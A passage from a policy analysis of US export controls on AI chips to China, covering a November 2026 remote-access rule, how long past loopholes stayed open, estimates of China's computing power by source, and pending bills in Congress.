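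Existing providers that have no licence when their 90 days run out "face future export restrictions". BIS will review licence applications case by case, including those to run Blackwell chips for a Chinese customer in a third country. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to sales of the same chips to China.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. It can plausibly say it needs many chips for this, and a data centre operator may struggle to tell whether the company also trains language models on them.

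### The limit in chips

The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The AI Diffusion Rule's cap for each Tier 2 country, a TPP of 790,000,000, gives nearly the same answer. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates that cap to roughly 50,000 H100s, or a TPP of 15,800 per chip. The scores below for the two Blackwell chips are derived from CSIS's conversions of the same cap.

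| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| GB300 | About 61,000 | About 197 |

The GB300s would fit in fewer than three full racks. Later chips will reach the limit in still smaller numbers unless BIS raises it.

The limit is low compared with the known rentals. INF Tech's chips are about seven times the limit, and Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been almost three times the limit.

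### Why the rule came in November 2026

BIS released the rule four days after the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported that Huang had stepped down as head of Nvidia. He had come under scrutiny over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect Megaspeed of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business.

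The government had long known of the suspicions. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed was formed only in 2023, and the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and helped inspect Megaspeed's sites the following month. Nvidia stopped selling to the company at about the same time.

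The scandal led to a dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Trump was talking about Megaspeed, not the remote access rule, but the same worry could easily have delayed both.

Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the rule instead of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is very unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS gave a different reason for the rule, that progress in cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips from abroad, but this was already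 true in 2023.

The scandal cannot have produced the whole rule. The document is 132 pages long (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and also covers chip factories and five high-risk countries. Before BIS released the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as nearly ready and said it could help the department answer its critics. Much of the text probably existed before the scandal, and the scandal made further delay politically damaging. The timing suggests that this pressure mattered. BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, although the administration had often postponed controls for the sake of such meetings.

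Chinese companies anticipated the restriction. On 12 November, Reuters reported that some had contacted data centre operators about reserving capacity, and that a large Chinese cloud company had discussed doing the same. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the report relied on three unnamed people. Reserving capacity should help less than stockpiling chips or memory did, because a renter depends on a provider that may need a licence to continue.

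### Disputes over the new control

Critics doubted that anyone could enforce such a rule even before BIS published it. Tan describes how a Chinese company could rent through anonymous shell companies, hide its location or spread its work over several clusters. Most of the checking falls to the cloud providers, since BIS already has trouble tracking physical chips. Providers also have a financial reason not to check closely, because Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often sign contracts for five to seven years.

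But large rentals are easier to find than smuggled chips. A data centre cannot move, it uses a lot of electricity, and its operator usually knows who is paying for hundreds of expensive chips over several years. The operator will also want to buy newer chips, so it has something to lose if BIS catches it. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose, and might keep its Chinese customers after the 90 days and accept the risk of future restrictions.

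Renting just below the limit is an obvious way around the rule. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres without any of them needing a licence. Any one of those clusters could repeat V3's final training run in about five months, assuming an H100 works as fast as an H800. A company could also use separate clusters for experiments or for serving customers, which don't require all the chips to work together.

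The wording may allow more than that. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If the limit applies to each customer separately, one data centre could serve each of ten unrelated Chinese companies with 750 H100s.

Still, Chinese companies could not maintain their present scale of rentals by splitting them across sites. At 758 H100s per site, they would need about 880 unconnected data centres to keep the 670,000 H100-equivalents in King's lower estimate. Training a leading model across unconnected sites would also be very slow. If operators obey the limit, it therefore seems likely to stop the largest training runs while leaving room for smaller companies. If BIS had set the limit lower, many more providers would have had to investigate ordinary customers. BIS is taking comments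 on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Providers can answer that BIS had told the public since 2009 that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. It would be hard to justify punishing companies for ordinary rentals made in reliance on those published opinions. BIS may have a better case against a provider that knew its customer was working for the Chinese military, because separate rules on military users already applied.

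The countries that host the data centres complain that they could lose customers and revenue because of an American decision about buildings on their own soil. CNBC reported in August 2026 that companies were planning 31 data centres of at least 100 megawatts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where only two that large were operating. Tan warns that American demands could push the region towards Chinese chips and technical standards.

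That risk seems limited for now, because Chinese companies don't have enough AI chips for their own market and can spare few for export. Malaysia's government has not openly opposed the American policy. A few days before the rule came out, its trade ministry said it would not let anyone use Malaysia to get around export controls. Host governments may become less cooperative once Chinese suppliers have more chips to export.

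Section 744.24 applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it seems to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips in the United States, as ByteDance reportedly did from Oracle in 2024. Tan expected a rule limited to foreign data centres to encourage such rentals. American officials could watch these customers more closely, and could probably cut them off quickly in an emergency. But BIS has few ways to restrict the rentals unless the Senate passes the Remote Access Security Act.

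## What the six cases show about the length and cost of delay

The six gaps stayed open for 350 to 1,490 days, with a median of about 21 months. In the table, "est." marks a date or quantity based on unnamed sources, inference or modelling. The table includes foreign memory but leaves out the TSMC dies, which Huawei got illegally. The subsidiaries row follows Inspur, the best-documented example.

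Several quantities are in H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

| Gap | Opened | Officials aware by | Text published | In effect | Instrument | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 7 Nov 2022 | Dec 2022 (est.) | 17 Oct 2023 | 23 Oct 2023 | Interim final rule, applied early to Nvidia | 237,500 chips, or 155,000 H100e (est.) | Closed |
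| H20 | 9 Nov 2023 | Dec 2023 (est.) | 9 Apr 2025 | 9 Apr 2025 | Letter | 1.5 million chips, or 224,000 H100e (est.) | Licence needed, but available since July 2025 |
| Foreign memory | 21 Oct 2022 | July 2024 (est.) | 2 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | Published rule | 11.4 million stacks from Samsung (est.) | Closed |
| Inspur's subsidiaries | 2 Mar 2023 | 7 Mar 2023 | 25 Mar 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 | Entity List | Unknown | Six listed; general rule suspended to 10 Jan 2027 |
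| Chinese-owned buyers abroad | 13 May 2025 | 29 May 2026 (est.) | 31 May 2026 | 31 May 2026 | Guidance | Hundreds of thousands of chips (est.) | Closed |
| Remote use | 21 Oct 2022 | 17 Oct 2023 | 15 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | Interim final rule | 1,026,000 H100e (est.) | Closed for large users; existing providers have until 17 Feb 2027 |

Adding the last two quantities could count some chips twice. ChinaTalk's figure for remote use includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, and those companies' subsidiaries may have bought some of the chips while the ultimate-parent test was in doubt.

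The H800 may also have been on sale for longer than the 216 days counted from the first press report, because Epoch AI dates the chip's first sales to late 2022.

### Where the time went

The next table splits each open period at the first evidence that officials knew of the gap. If that evidence is dated only by month, the split is on the last day of that month.

| Gap | Noticing (days) | Deciding and drafting | Taking effect | Total |
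|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 54 | 290 | 6 | 350 |
| H20 | 52 | 465 | 0 | 517 |
| Foreign memory | 649 | 124 | 29 | 802 |
| Inspur's subsidiaries | 5 | 749 | 0 | 754 |
| Chinese-owned buyers abroad | 381 | 2 | 0 | 383 |
| Remote use | 361 | 1,125 | 4 | 1,490 |
| All six | 1,502 | 2,755 | 39 | 4,296 |

Deciding and drafting took 64% of the time and noticing took 35%. The true share for deciding is probably higher, because officials may know about a gap long before any evidence of it becomes public. In the memory row, for example, BIS must have been working on the control before the plans leaked in July 2024, so some of the 649 days counted as noticing belong under deciding and drafting.

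The H20 case could reduce the share of the delay spent deciding. If officials understood the chip's value only in December 2024, when BIS restricted fast memory, they took 389 days to notice the gap and 128 to decide what to do. Deciding would still account for 56% of the total delay across the cases.

Waiting for rules to take effect made up less than 1% of the total delay, but it mattered a lot in one case. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 61% of its memory stacks in the last 29 days before the gap closed, which were less than 4% of the time it was open.

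BIS could also reopen a gap much faster than it closed one. The Affiliates Rule came 942 days after the Inspur listing. The rule's suspension, set out in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), took effect 11 days after the Treasury Secretary announced it.

These six gaps are not a representative sample. They are well known partly because they lasted long enough to matter, and a gap that officials fixed before anyone used it would leave little trace. BIS closed one of the 2020 Huawei gaps 94 days after the previous revision. But the sample also omits gaps that nobody has discovered yet.

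### A model of the update interval

Suppose BIS revises a control every *T* months, and a company brings a compliant product to market *d* months after each revision. If each revision closes the previous gap, some gap is open for this share of the time:

Share of time open = (T − d) ÷ T

If *d* is as long as *T* or longer, the share is zero, because BIS changes the limits before the product arrives.

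For the A800, *T* was about 12 months and *d* about one, which gives 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. Nvidia took longer to start selling the H20. Epoch AI dates the chip's first sales to February 2024, about three and a half months after the October 2023 revision. The table shows how shorter intervals would have worked against each chip.

| Interval between revisions | Open share if d = 1 month (A800) | Open share if d = 3.5 months (H20) |
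|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 92% | 71% |
| 6 months | 83% | 42% |
| 3 months | 67% | 0% |

More frequent revisions achieve little against a company that can respond in a month. If BIS revised its limits four times a year, a gap would still be open two-thirds of the time, though each gap would last two months instead of 11. Quarterly revisions would prevent any gap if the company needed three and a half months to respond. The designer's speed therefore matters as much as the regulator's, and officials misjudged it badly in 2022.

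### Why a month of delay is not always worth the same

The model measures how long a delay lasts, but the number of chips Chinese companies buy during the delay is what matters. Sales of a new chip usually start slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, Nvidia sold about 29,250 A800s and only 7,397 H800s in the first quarter of 2023. ChinaTalk, which uses Epoch's data, puts total H800 sales at about 116,000. Even if Nvidia sold as many H800s in late 2022 as in the following quarter, about 87% of the total went to China after March 2023.

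If BIS had revised its limits after six months, in April 2023, it could have prevented most H800 sales. In the model, the same change lowers the open share only from 92% to 83%, because the model treats the next compliant chip as equal to the last one, although the H20 was much slower than the H800.

H20 sales were also heavy near the end. Epoch AI records $4.6 billion in H20 sales in spring 2025. At $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, or a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of total H20s.

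The whole market is growing as well. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales through a gap grow at the same rate as the market, the quantity that gets through is:

Quantity = R × (gᵗ − 1) ÷ ln g

Here *R* is the yearly rate of sales when the gap opens, *g* is the yearly growth factor, and *t* is the number of years the gap stays open. With *g* at 2.5, a gap that lasts a year lets through 1.64 × *R*, and one that lasts six months lets through 0.63 × *R*. Closing the gap after six months instead of a year would therefore stop 61% of the chips, not 50%. A gap of the same length that opened a year later would let through 2.5 times as much computing power.

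Whether the later gap does more harm depends on what officials want. If they want to keep a Chinese company from training a model of a given size, the absolute quantity of computing power matters, and it rises quickly. If they want to preserve the American lead, they should compare that quantity with the world's stock of computing power. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By that comparison, the later gap is no worse than the earlier one.

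The model has other limits:

- It suits the A800, H800 and H20, which a company designed in response to a rule. The routes through subsidiaries and foreign data centres were open from the start, so *d* was zero and the share was 100% until BIS acted.
- It assumes that every revision closes a gap without creating another. The doubt over the ultimate-parent test came from a revision, so frequent changes could also mean more accidents.
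- It ignores stockpiling. A buyer who knows that the limits change every six months can place larger orders just before each change.

### What caused the gaps

The original mistake doesn't explain well how long each gap lasted. BIS misjudged which chip features matter when it exempted chips with slow links in 2022 and left out memory bandwidth in 2023, and the resulting gaps lasted 350 and 517 days. But the government could have stopped sales of a named chip by letter at any time, as it eventually did with the H20.

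The Entity List's treatment of subsidiaries doesn't explain the two-year delay in listing six Inspur subsidiaries either, because BIS could have listed them as soon as it had the evidence. BIS had a stronger legal excuse for leaving the remote access gap open, its 2009 opinion on cloud services, but it eventually closed the gap without any new power from Congress.

The doubt over Chinese-owned buyers abroad seems to have come from a drafting error. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* describes industry-wide confusion that could have led companies to break the rules inadvertently. This gap was also the easiest to fix, requiring only a one-page notice.

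BIS therefore had a quick tool available in four of the six cases, whether a letter, an addition to a list or a published clarification. Letters might also have worked for memory, since three companies dominate that market and the Commerce Department sent a letter to TSMC. The remote access gap is the only one that clearly needed a long new rule.

Choosing to wait or trade accounts for more of the delay than any of these mistakes. The clearest recent example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that the Commerce Department delayed adding the company to the Entity List for months, although Bessent and others wanted it listed. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026, within weeks of the scandal over Huang.

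Some of the waiting had good reasons. BIS improved its definition of chip performance during the A800 delay, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule got China to lift its restrictions on rare earths. The delays were still choices, and a faster drafting process would not have prevented them.

### China's computing power by source

The sources of China's computing power help show how much the gaps matter. ChinaTalk's breakdown from early 2026 is the fullest published, and it covers both chips that Chinese companies own and chips they can use remotely.

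| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Remote use | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

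The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips are the most reliable, because the sellers publish accounts or sales data. The other two figures come from simulations that draw repeatedly from ranges of plausible values, and one new report can change them a lot. For example, a smuggling indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing the work of China's AI companies requires, also came to about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts did not share their numbers until they had finished, so the agreement is some evidence for the total. But the second analyst admits to much guesswork and says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The comparison also doesn't check how the total is divided between sources.

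China's share of the world's AI computing power is another rough check on the total. ChinaTalk cites a world stock of 20 million H100e, and China's chips, excluding remote use, would be about 9% of that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs and production records, that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

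Estimates of smuggling differ more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch counts about a quarter more chips than ChinaTalk and assumes that more of them were powerful recent models. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If these were all Blackwells, in 72-chip racks that each use 130 kilowatts, there would be about 830,000 of them, equivalent to some two million H100s. That total would be lower if some were older chips. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also appears to include 2026, unlike Epoch's.

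### The case that delay was secondary

China got computing power equal to about 400,000 H100s from the A800, the H800, the H20 and AMD's equivalent of the H20. That is 14% of ChinaTalk's total for China, and less than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. If regulators had closed every such gap on the first day, China would still have most of the computing power it has now.

It would probably not have denied China even the full 14%, because some buyers who can no longer get chips legally turn to smugglers. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the rise to changes in the controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in about three months after the H20 letter.

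Licences could also have outweighed the gaps. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials approved more than 879,000 chips in about six months. If most were H200s, that is over twice the computing power that China got from compliant chips in two and a half years. Only a small part arrived, largely because of Beijing's restrictions. (The estimate from IAPS that exports at the full cap would raise China's processing power by 250% seems to compare them with about one year of Chinese production. Compared with ChinaTalk's total, the increase would be closer to a third.)

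Chinese chip production may eventually matter more than anything BIS does about gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, down from a claimed 95% in 2022. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States shut off remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, it would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times. Under the same policy, the ratio in 2030 could be from five to 17, depending on how well China expands its production.

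This is a strong argument against treating the update interval as the main problem, but a much weaker one against treating delay in general that way.

Remote use, the largest source in ChinaTalk's table, is also a gap that BIS left open for 49 months. Adding it to the compliant chips raises the share from 14% to 50%. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use remote chips for large training runs, given the distance. That seems mistaken, since the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, not with China, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models in Southeast Asia.

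Chinese production is not a separate cause either. ChinaTalk's figure includes about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the 910C, together worth 701,000 H100e. Each 910B uses one die and each 910C uses two, so these chips needed 1.9 million dies. TSMC had made between two and three million for Huawei, so it could have supplied them all, although SMIC also made some. The TSMC dies were illegal, but much of the memory came through a gap in the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

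Counting all of Huawei's chips as products of delay raises the share to 75%. That is too high, because Huawei would have made some chips anyway and the dies resulted from an enforcement failure rather than delay. The share depends heavily on which chips one attributes to delay.

H100-equivalents also understate the H20, because they measure only calculating speed. China's 1.5 million H20s have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100e would have little more than a third of that if they were all H100s. For running models, the H20 gap probably gave China more than smuggling did. Chinese companies could also buy H20s openly with support from Nvidia, which ChinaTalk notes would not service large clusters of smuggled chips.

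Finally, the totals don't show when the chips arrived. By the end of 2023, China had legally bought about 218,000 H100e from foreign companies, 71% of it in A800s and H800s. Large-scale smuggling had barely begun, and according to ChinaTalk, Huawei did not start producing the 910B and 910C until early 2024. The slow response to Nvidia's altered chips was therefore probably the main reason Chinese developers had the computing power they did in 2023. Smuggling, Huawei's chips and remote use later mattered more.

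## Proposals for closing gaps faster, and their costs

Most proposals for closing gaps faster would help officials notice a gap or write a rule. Fewer would make them decide sooner, although deciding and drafting took about two-thirds of the time in the six cases. Three bills now close to passing would instead take some of the decisions away from BIS.

### Forecasting which chips will matter

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed a technical team to warn the White House about changes in AI that affect the controls. The team would study unreleased models, new research and foreign chip production, predict their effects on national security, and advise on the export limits. The Institute for Progress wanted to put the team in the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, the government's standards agency. NIST can hire more flexibly and pay more than most agencies.

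The benefit depends on when the team's advice arrives. Officials seem to have noticed the A800 and the H20 within two months, so spotting those chips at once would have saved little time. Advice in mid-2024 that inference had become important could have saved most of a year on the H20. Persuading BIS to limit memory bandwidth in October 2023 would have prevented that gap, but reasoning models were still almost a year away.

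The main objection is that a team which had correctly predicted the importance of inference might also have predicted things that didn't happen, in which case BIS would have restricted harmless products. Also, the team could only advise, and officials who already understood the A800 still took ten months to act.

Hiring more people at BIS has similar limits. It would help companies that are waiting for licences. In CSIS's March 2026 survey, 54% of respondents said they had lost business because of licensing delays, and 42% had more than $10 million of exports held up. It might also free officials to write rules. But BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China in six months when its leaders wanted to, so its delays were not always due to a lack of staff.

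### Reviews on a fixed schedule

BIS revised the chip controls about once a year from October 2022, but was not required to. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* dates the last substantive update before the 2026 debate in Congress to December 2024, not counting the foundry rule of January 2025. Congress could require BIS to review its limits every six or twelve months and publish either new limits or its reasons for keeping the old ones.

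Regular deadlines for reviewing the controls would shorten the deciding stage if officials are just slow, but an administration that prefers to wait could complete each review and change nothing. Buyers would also know when to place large orders, and a company that can alter a chip in a month would still have a gap open for most of the time between reviews.

### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried frequent revisions before, with computers. In the 1990s it limited exports by a computer's theoretical speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The score for one processor was:

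Theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

*R* is the processor's speed in millions of operations per second, and the word length is in bits. A 64-bit processor's score equaled its full speed, and a 32-bit processor's score was two-thirds of its speed. In the simplest case, exporters added 75% of the score of each additional processor that shared the same memory, so four 64-bit processors with a speed of 1,000 each scored 3,250.

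The government sorted countries into four groups. The third included China, Russia, India and Israel, and civilian buyers there could import computers up to certain limits without an individual licence.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

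The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months, but it was still often out of date.

Congress slowed the process through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, after American computers turned up in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group, and officials had ten days to object. The president could raise that threshold only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days.

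By 1999 the limit was low enough to cover ordinary products such as Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. President Clinton announced a higher notification level that July, but it took effect only in January 2000, and he announced the next increase within days. His administration had promised to review the limits every six months, but each increase took six months to take effect, by which time the next review was due. Later in 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

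The slow cycle therefore restricted goods that officials no longer wanted to restrict, the opposite of the error in the A800 and H20 cases. A fixed limit on AI chips can lead to both errors, because designers get around it by improving a feature it doesn't measure, and ordinary products gradually improve until they reach it.

GAO thought timing was not the only problem. In December 2000 it called the system ineffective because the limits applied to single machines, and a buyer could link many smaller ones to get the same power. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure and recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives. In 2002 it criticised the administration for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS without properly analysing what foreign militaries could do with such computers. By then officials had revised the limit five times without fixing the measure's flaws. BIS replaced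 the measure in 2006.

### Letters first, rules afterwards

The Institute for Progress recommended that BIS stop H20 sales by letter and then write an interim final rule covering inference chips generally. It suggested two versions of the rule. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with memory that BIS already controls as a separate component, which would let the agency reuse existing definitions. Or it could add a limit on memory bandwidth, which would be easier to update.

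This order of work could save more time than better forecasting. BIS had a quick tool in four of the six cases, and in those four a combined 1,506 days passed between the first evidence that officials knew and the publication of a remedy, 35% of the total for all six. BIS would not have saved all of that time, because it needed evidence before listing Inspur's subsidiaries.

The drawback is that a letter is private and easy to withdraw. Competitors may not know what it says, and the government can use it for purposes that would draw criticism in a published rule. When the administration restricted chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies, and according to CSIS its urgency did not fade after the controls ended.

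BIS could limit this problem by publishing the technical terms of each letter and letting it expire after, say, six months unless a rule replaced it. But the gap would reopen if the rule were late, as many of these rules were.

### Exact limits or broad standards

Manufacturers can use an exact limit to design chips that avoid the control. The alternative is a standard that covers any chip about as useful as a restricted one. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced by six senators on 30 April, sets numerical limits but also covers products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the control list.

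This wording would probably have caught the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the chips they replaced. The H20 is a harder case because it was slightly better than the H100 at generating text for a single user and far worse at traditional training, so Nvidia could have argued either way about whether the wording covered it. Someone at BIS would have had to decide, and the standard would have saved little time if nobody there wanted to make that decision.

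Vague standards also burden honest exporters. A company can face criminal penalties for breaking export rules, so its lawyers may block a doubtful sale that officials would have allowed. Two companies may read the same standard differently, and the more cautious one then loses the business. With an exact limit, an exporter can check a chip's specification sheet to see whether it can ship the chip.

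A duty to notify avoids some of this. The 2023 limits include one, but the H20 fell just outside it. If BIS had required notification for every data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, whatever its density, it would have known about the H20 before the first shipment. The burden would be modest, because few companies make such chips and each sells only a few models.

Notification, however, works only if the rule covers the products that AI companies buy, and Chinese companies have recently ordered millions of graphics cards. It also sets a deadline for officials to decide but doesn't determine their decision.

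A broad standard for buyers would be an ownership test like the one in the suspended Affiliates Rule, which shifts work from BIS to exporters. The U.S. Senate bill uses the ultimate-parent test for advanced chips. Putting the test in a statute would prevent BIS from accidentally casting doubt on it while reorganising its regulations, as it did in 2025, but companies could still hide or change their owners.

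### The three bills in Congress

None of the three main bills had become law by 4 December 2026, but all had a good chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill.

| Bill | Main provision | What it could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans the strongest chips for China and puts chip limits into law | Decisions about new chips designed around the limits |
| Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track chips abroad | Detection of smuggling |
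| MATCH Act | Gives allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment | Negotiations with allies |

In July the bills joined a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), but the next day the Senate withdrew the motion to take up its version. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed, and the final text was due within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

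A similar bill, the GAIN AI Act, failed at this point a year earlier. It would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that included it, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), but MeriTalk reported that the final agreement left it out. Faisal writes that Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support.

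**AI OVERWATCH.** The April text of this bill would have stopped both of Nvidia's methods for getting around the limits. It requires a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, for less powerful chips that are dense enough, and for chips that exceed any of three bandwidth limits:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second to the chip's memory
- 1,100 gigabytes per second to other chips
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

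The H20 is at almost three times the first of these limits. A successor that stayed below all the limits would need at least 50 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model, compared with 17.5 for the H20, and its links to other chips could carry only about 300 gigabytes per second.

The bill bans sales of stronger chips outright. For older models, the ban starts at a TPP of 21,000, just above the H200 and AMD's MI325X, or at a density of 21. For chips that went on the market after 1 January 2026, it starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if the chip is dense. The cutoff date lets the government keep allowing sales of older chips without encouraging companies to design new ones around the higher limit. Nvidia could not, for example, respond with a new chip with a TPP of 20,900.

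The weak part of the bill is its procedure for updating the limits. BIS could not change them until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and the bill sets no deadline for that strategy. By comparison, the wait that caused so much trouble in the 1990s was 180 days. After the 24 months, a change would still need a majority vote of an interagency committee, an updated strategy and 30 days' notice.

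The freeze may matter less than it seems. The bill also covers anything BIS classifies as an advanced AI chip on its control list, so BIS could apparently still tighten the controls by amending the list, but it could not loosen them. Errors of the MTOPS kind would also do less damage, since the limits apply only to data-centre products going to China and a few other countries, or to companies based there.

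The statute could still make mistakes in its definitions hard to correct. It calculates TPP using the formula in the control list of 1 January 2026, while the House bill uses the list of 15 December 2025. If BIS improved the formula, as it did in 2023, exporters might need to calculate two scores. The April text also exempts trusted American companies abroad from licence requirements in two named sections of the regulations. Seven months later, BIS put its remote access control in a third section, which the exemption would not cover.

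For chips below the ban's threshold, BIS would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice before approving a licence. It would also have to certify that the buyer has not helped and will not help China's military, directly or indirectly. Officials would find it very hard to certify this for a large Chinese cloud company. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, compares the House version with the procedure used for arms sales since 1976, under which Congress can pass a joint resolution to block a sale. But the president can veto such a resolution, as President Trump did with three in 2019.

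This review would slow the reopening of a gap but would not affect how fast BIS closes one. It might have revealed the approval of 879,000 chips while BIS was still considering it. Lawfare reports that the White House's AI czar criticised the bill, and describes the dispute as partly about whether Congress or the president controls export policy.

Since April, negotiators have shortened the bill's ban on the strongest chips from two years to 18 months. Faisal reports that the latest version also deals with Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Senator Jim Banks's office presents the bill as writing President Trump's existing policy into law (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

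**Chip Security.** This bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Institute for Progress recommends a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

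Tracking would mainly help BIS find smuggled chips. It could also show that many chips were in one Malaysian data centre, but not who was renting them. Foreign customers may distrust hardware that reports its location to an American company, and Chinese suppliers would surely use this in their advertising. Nvidia accepted part of the idea on 30 November, when it said it would require companies abroad that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for government audits.

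**MATCH.** The third bill addresses how long it takes to agree on controls with allies. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* (2026) would require officials to start negotiating immediately for countrywide controls on certain chipmaking equipment, and for a ban on supplying or servicing other equipment at named Chinese facilities. If allies have not acted within 150 days, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through a foreign direct product rule.

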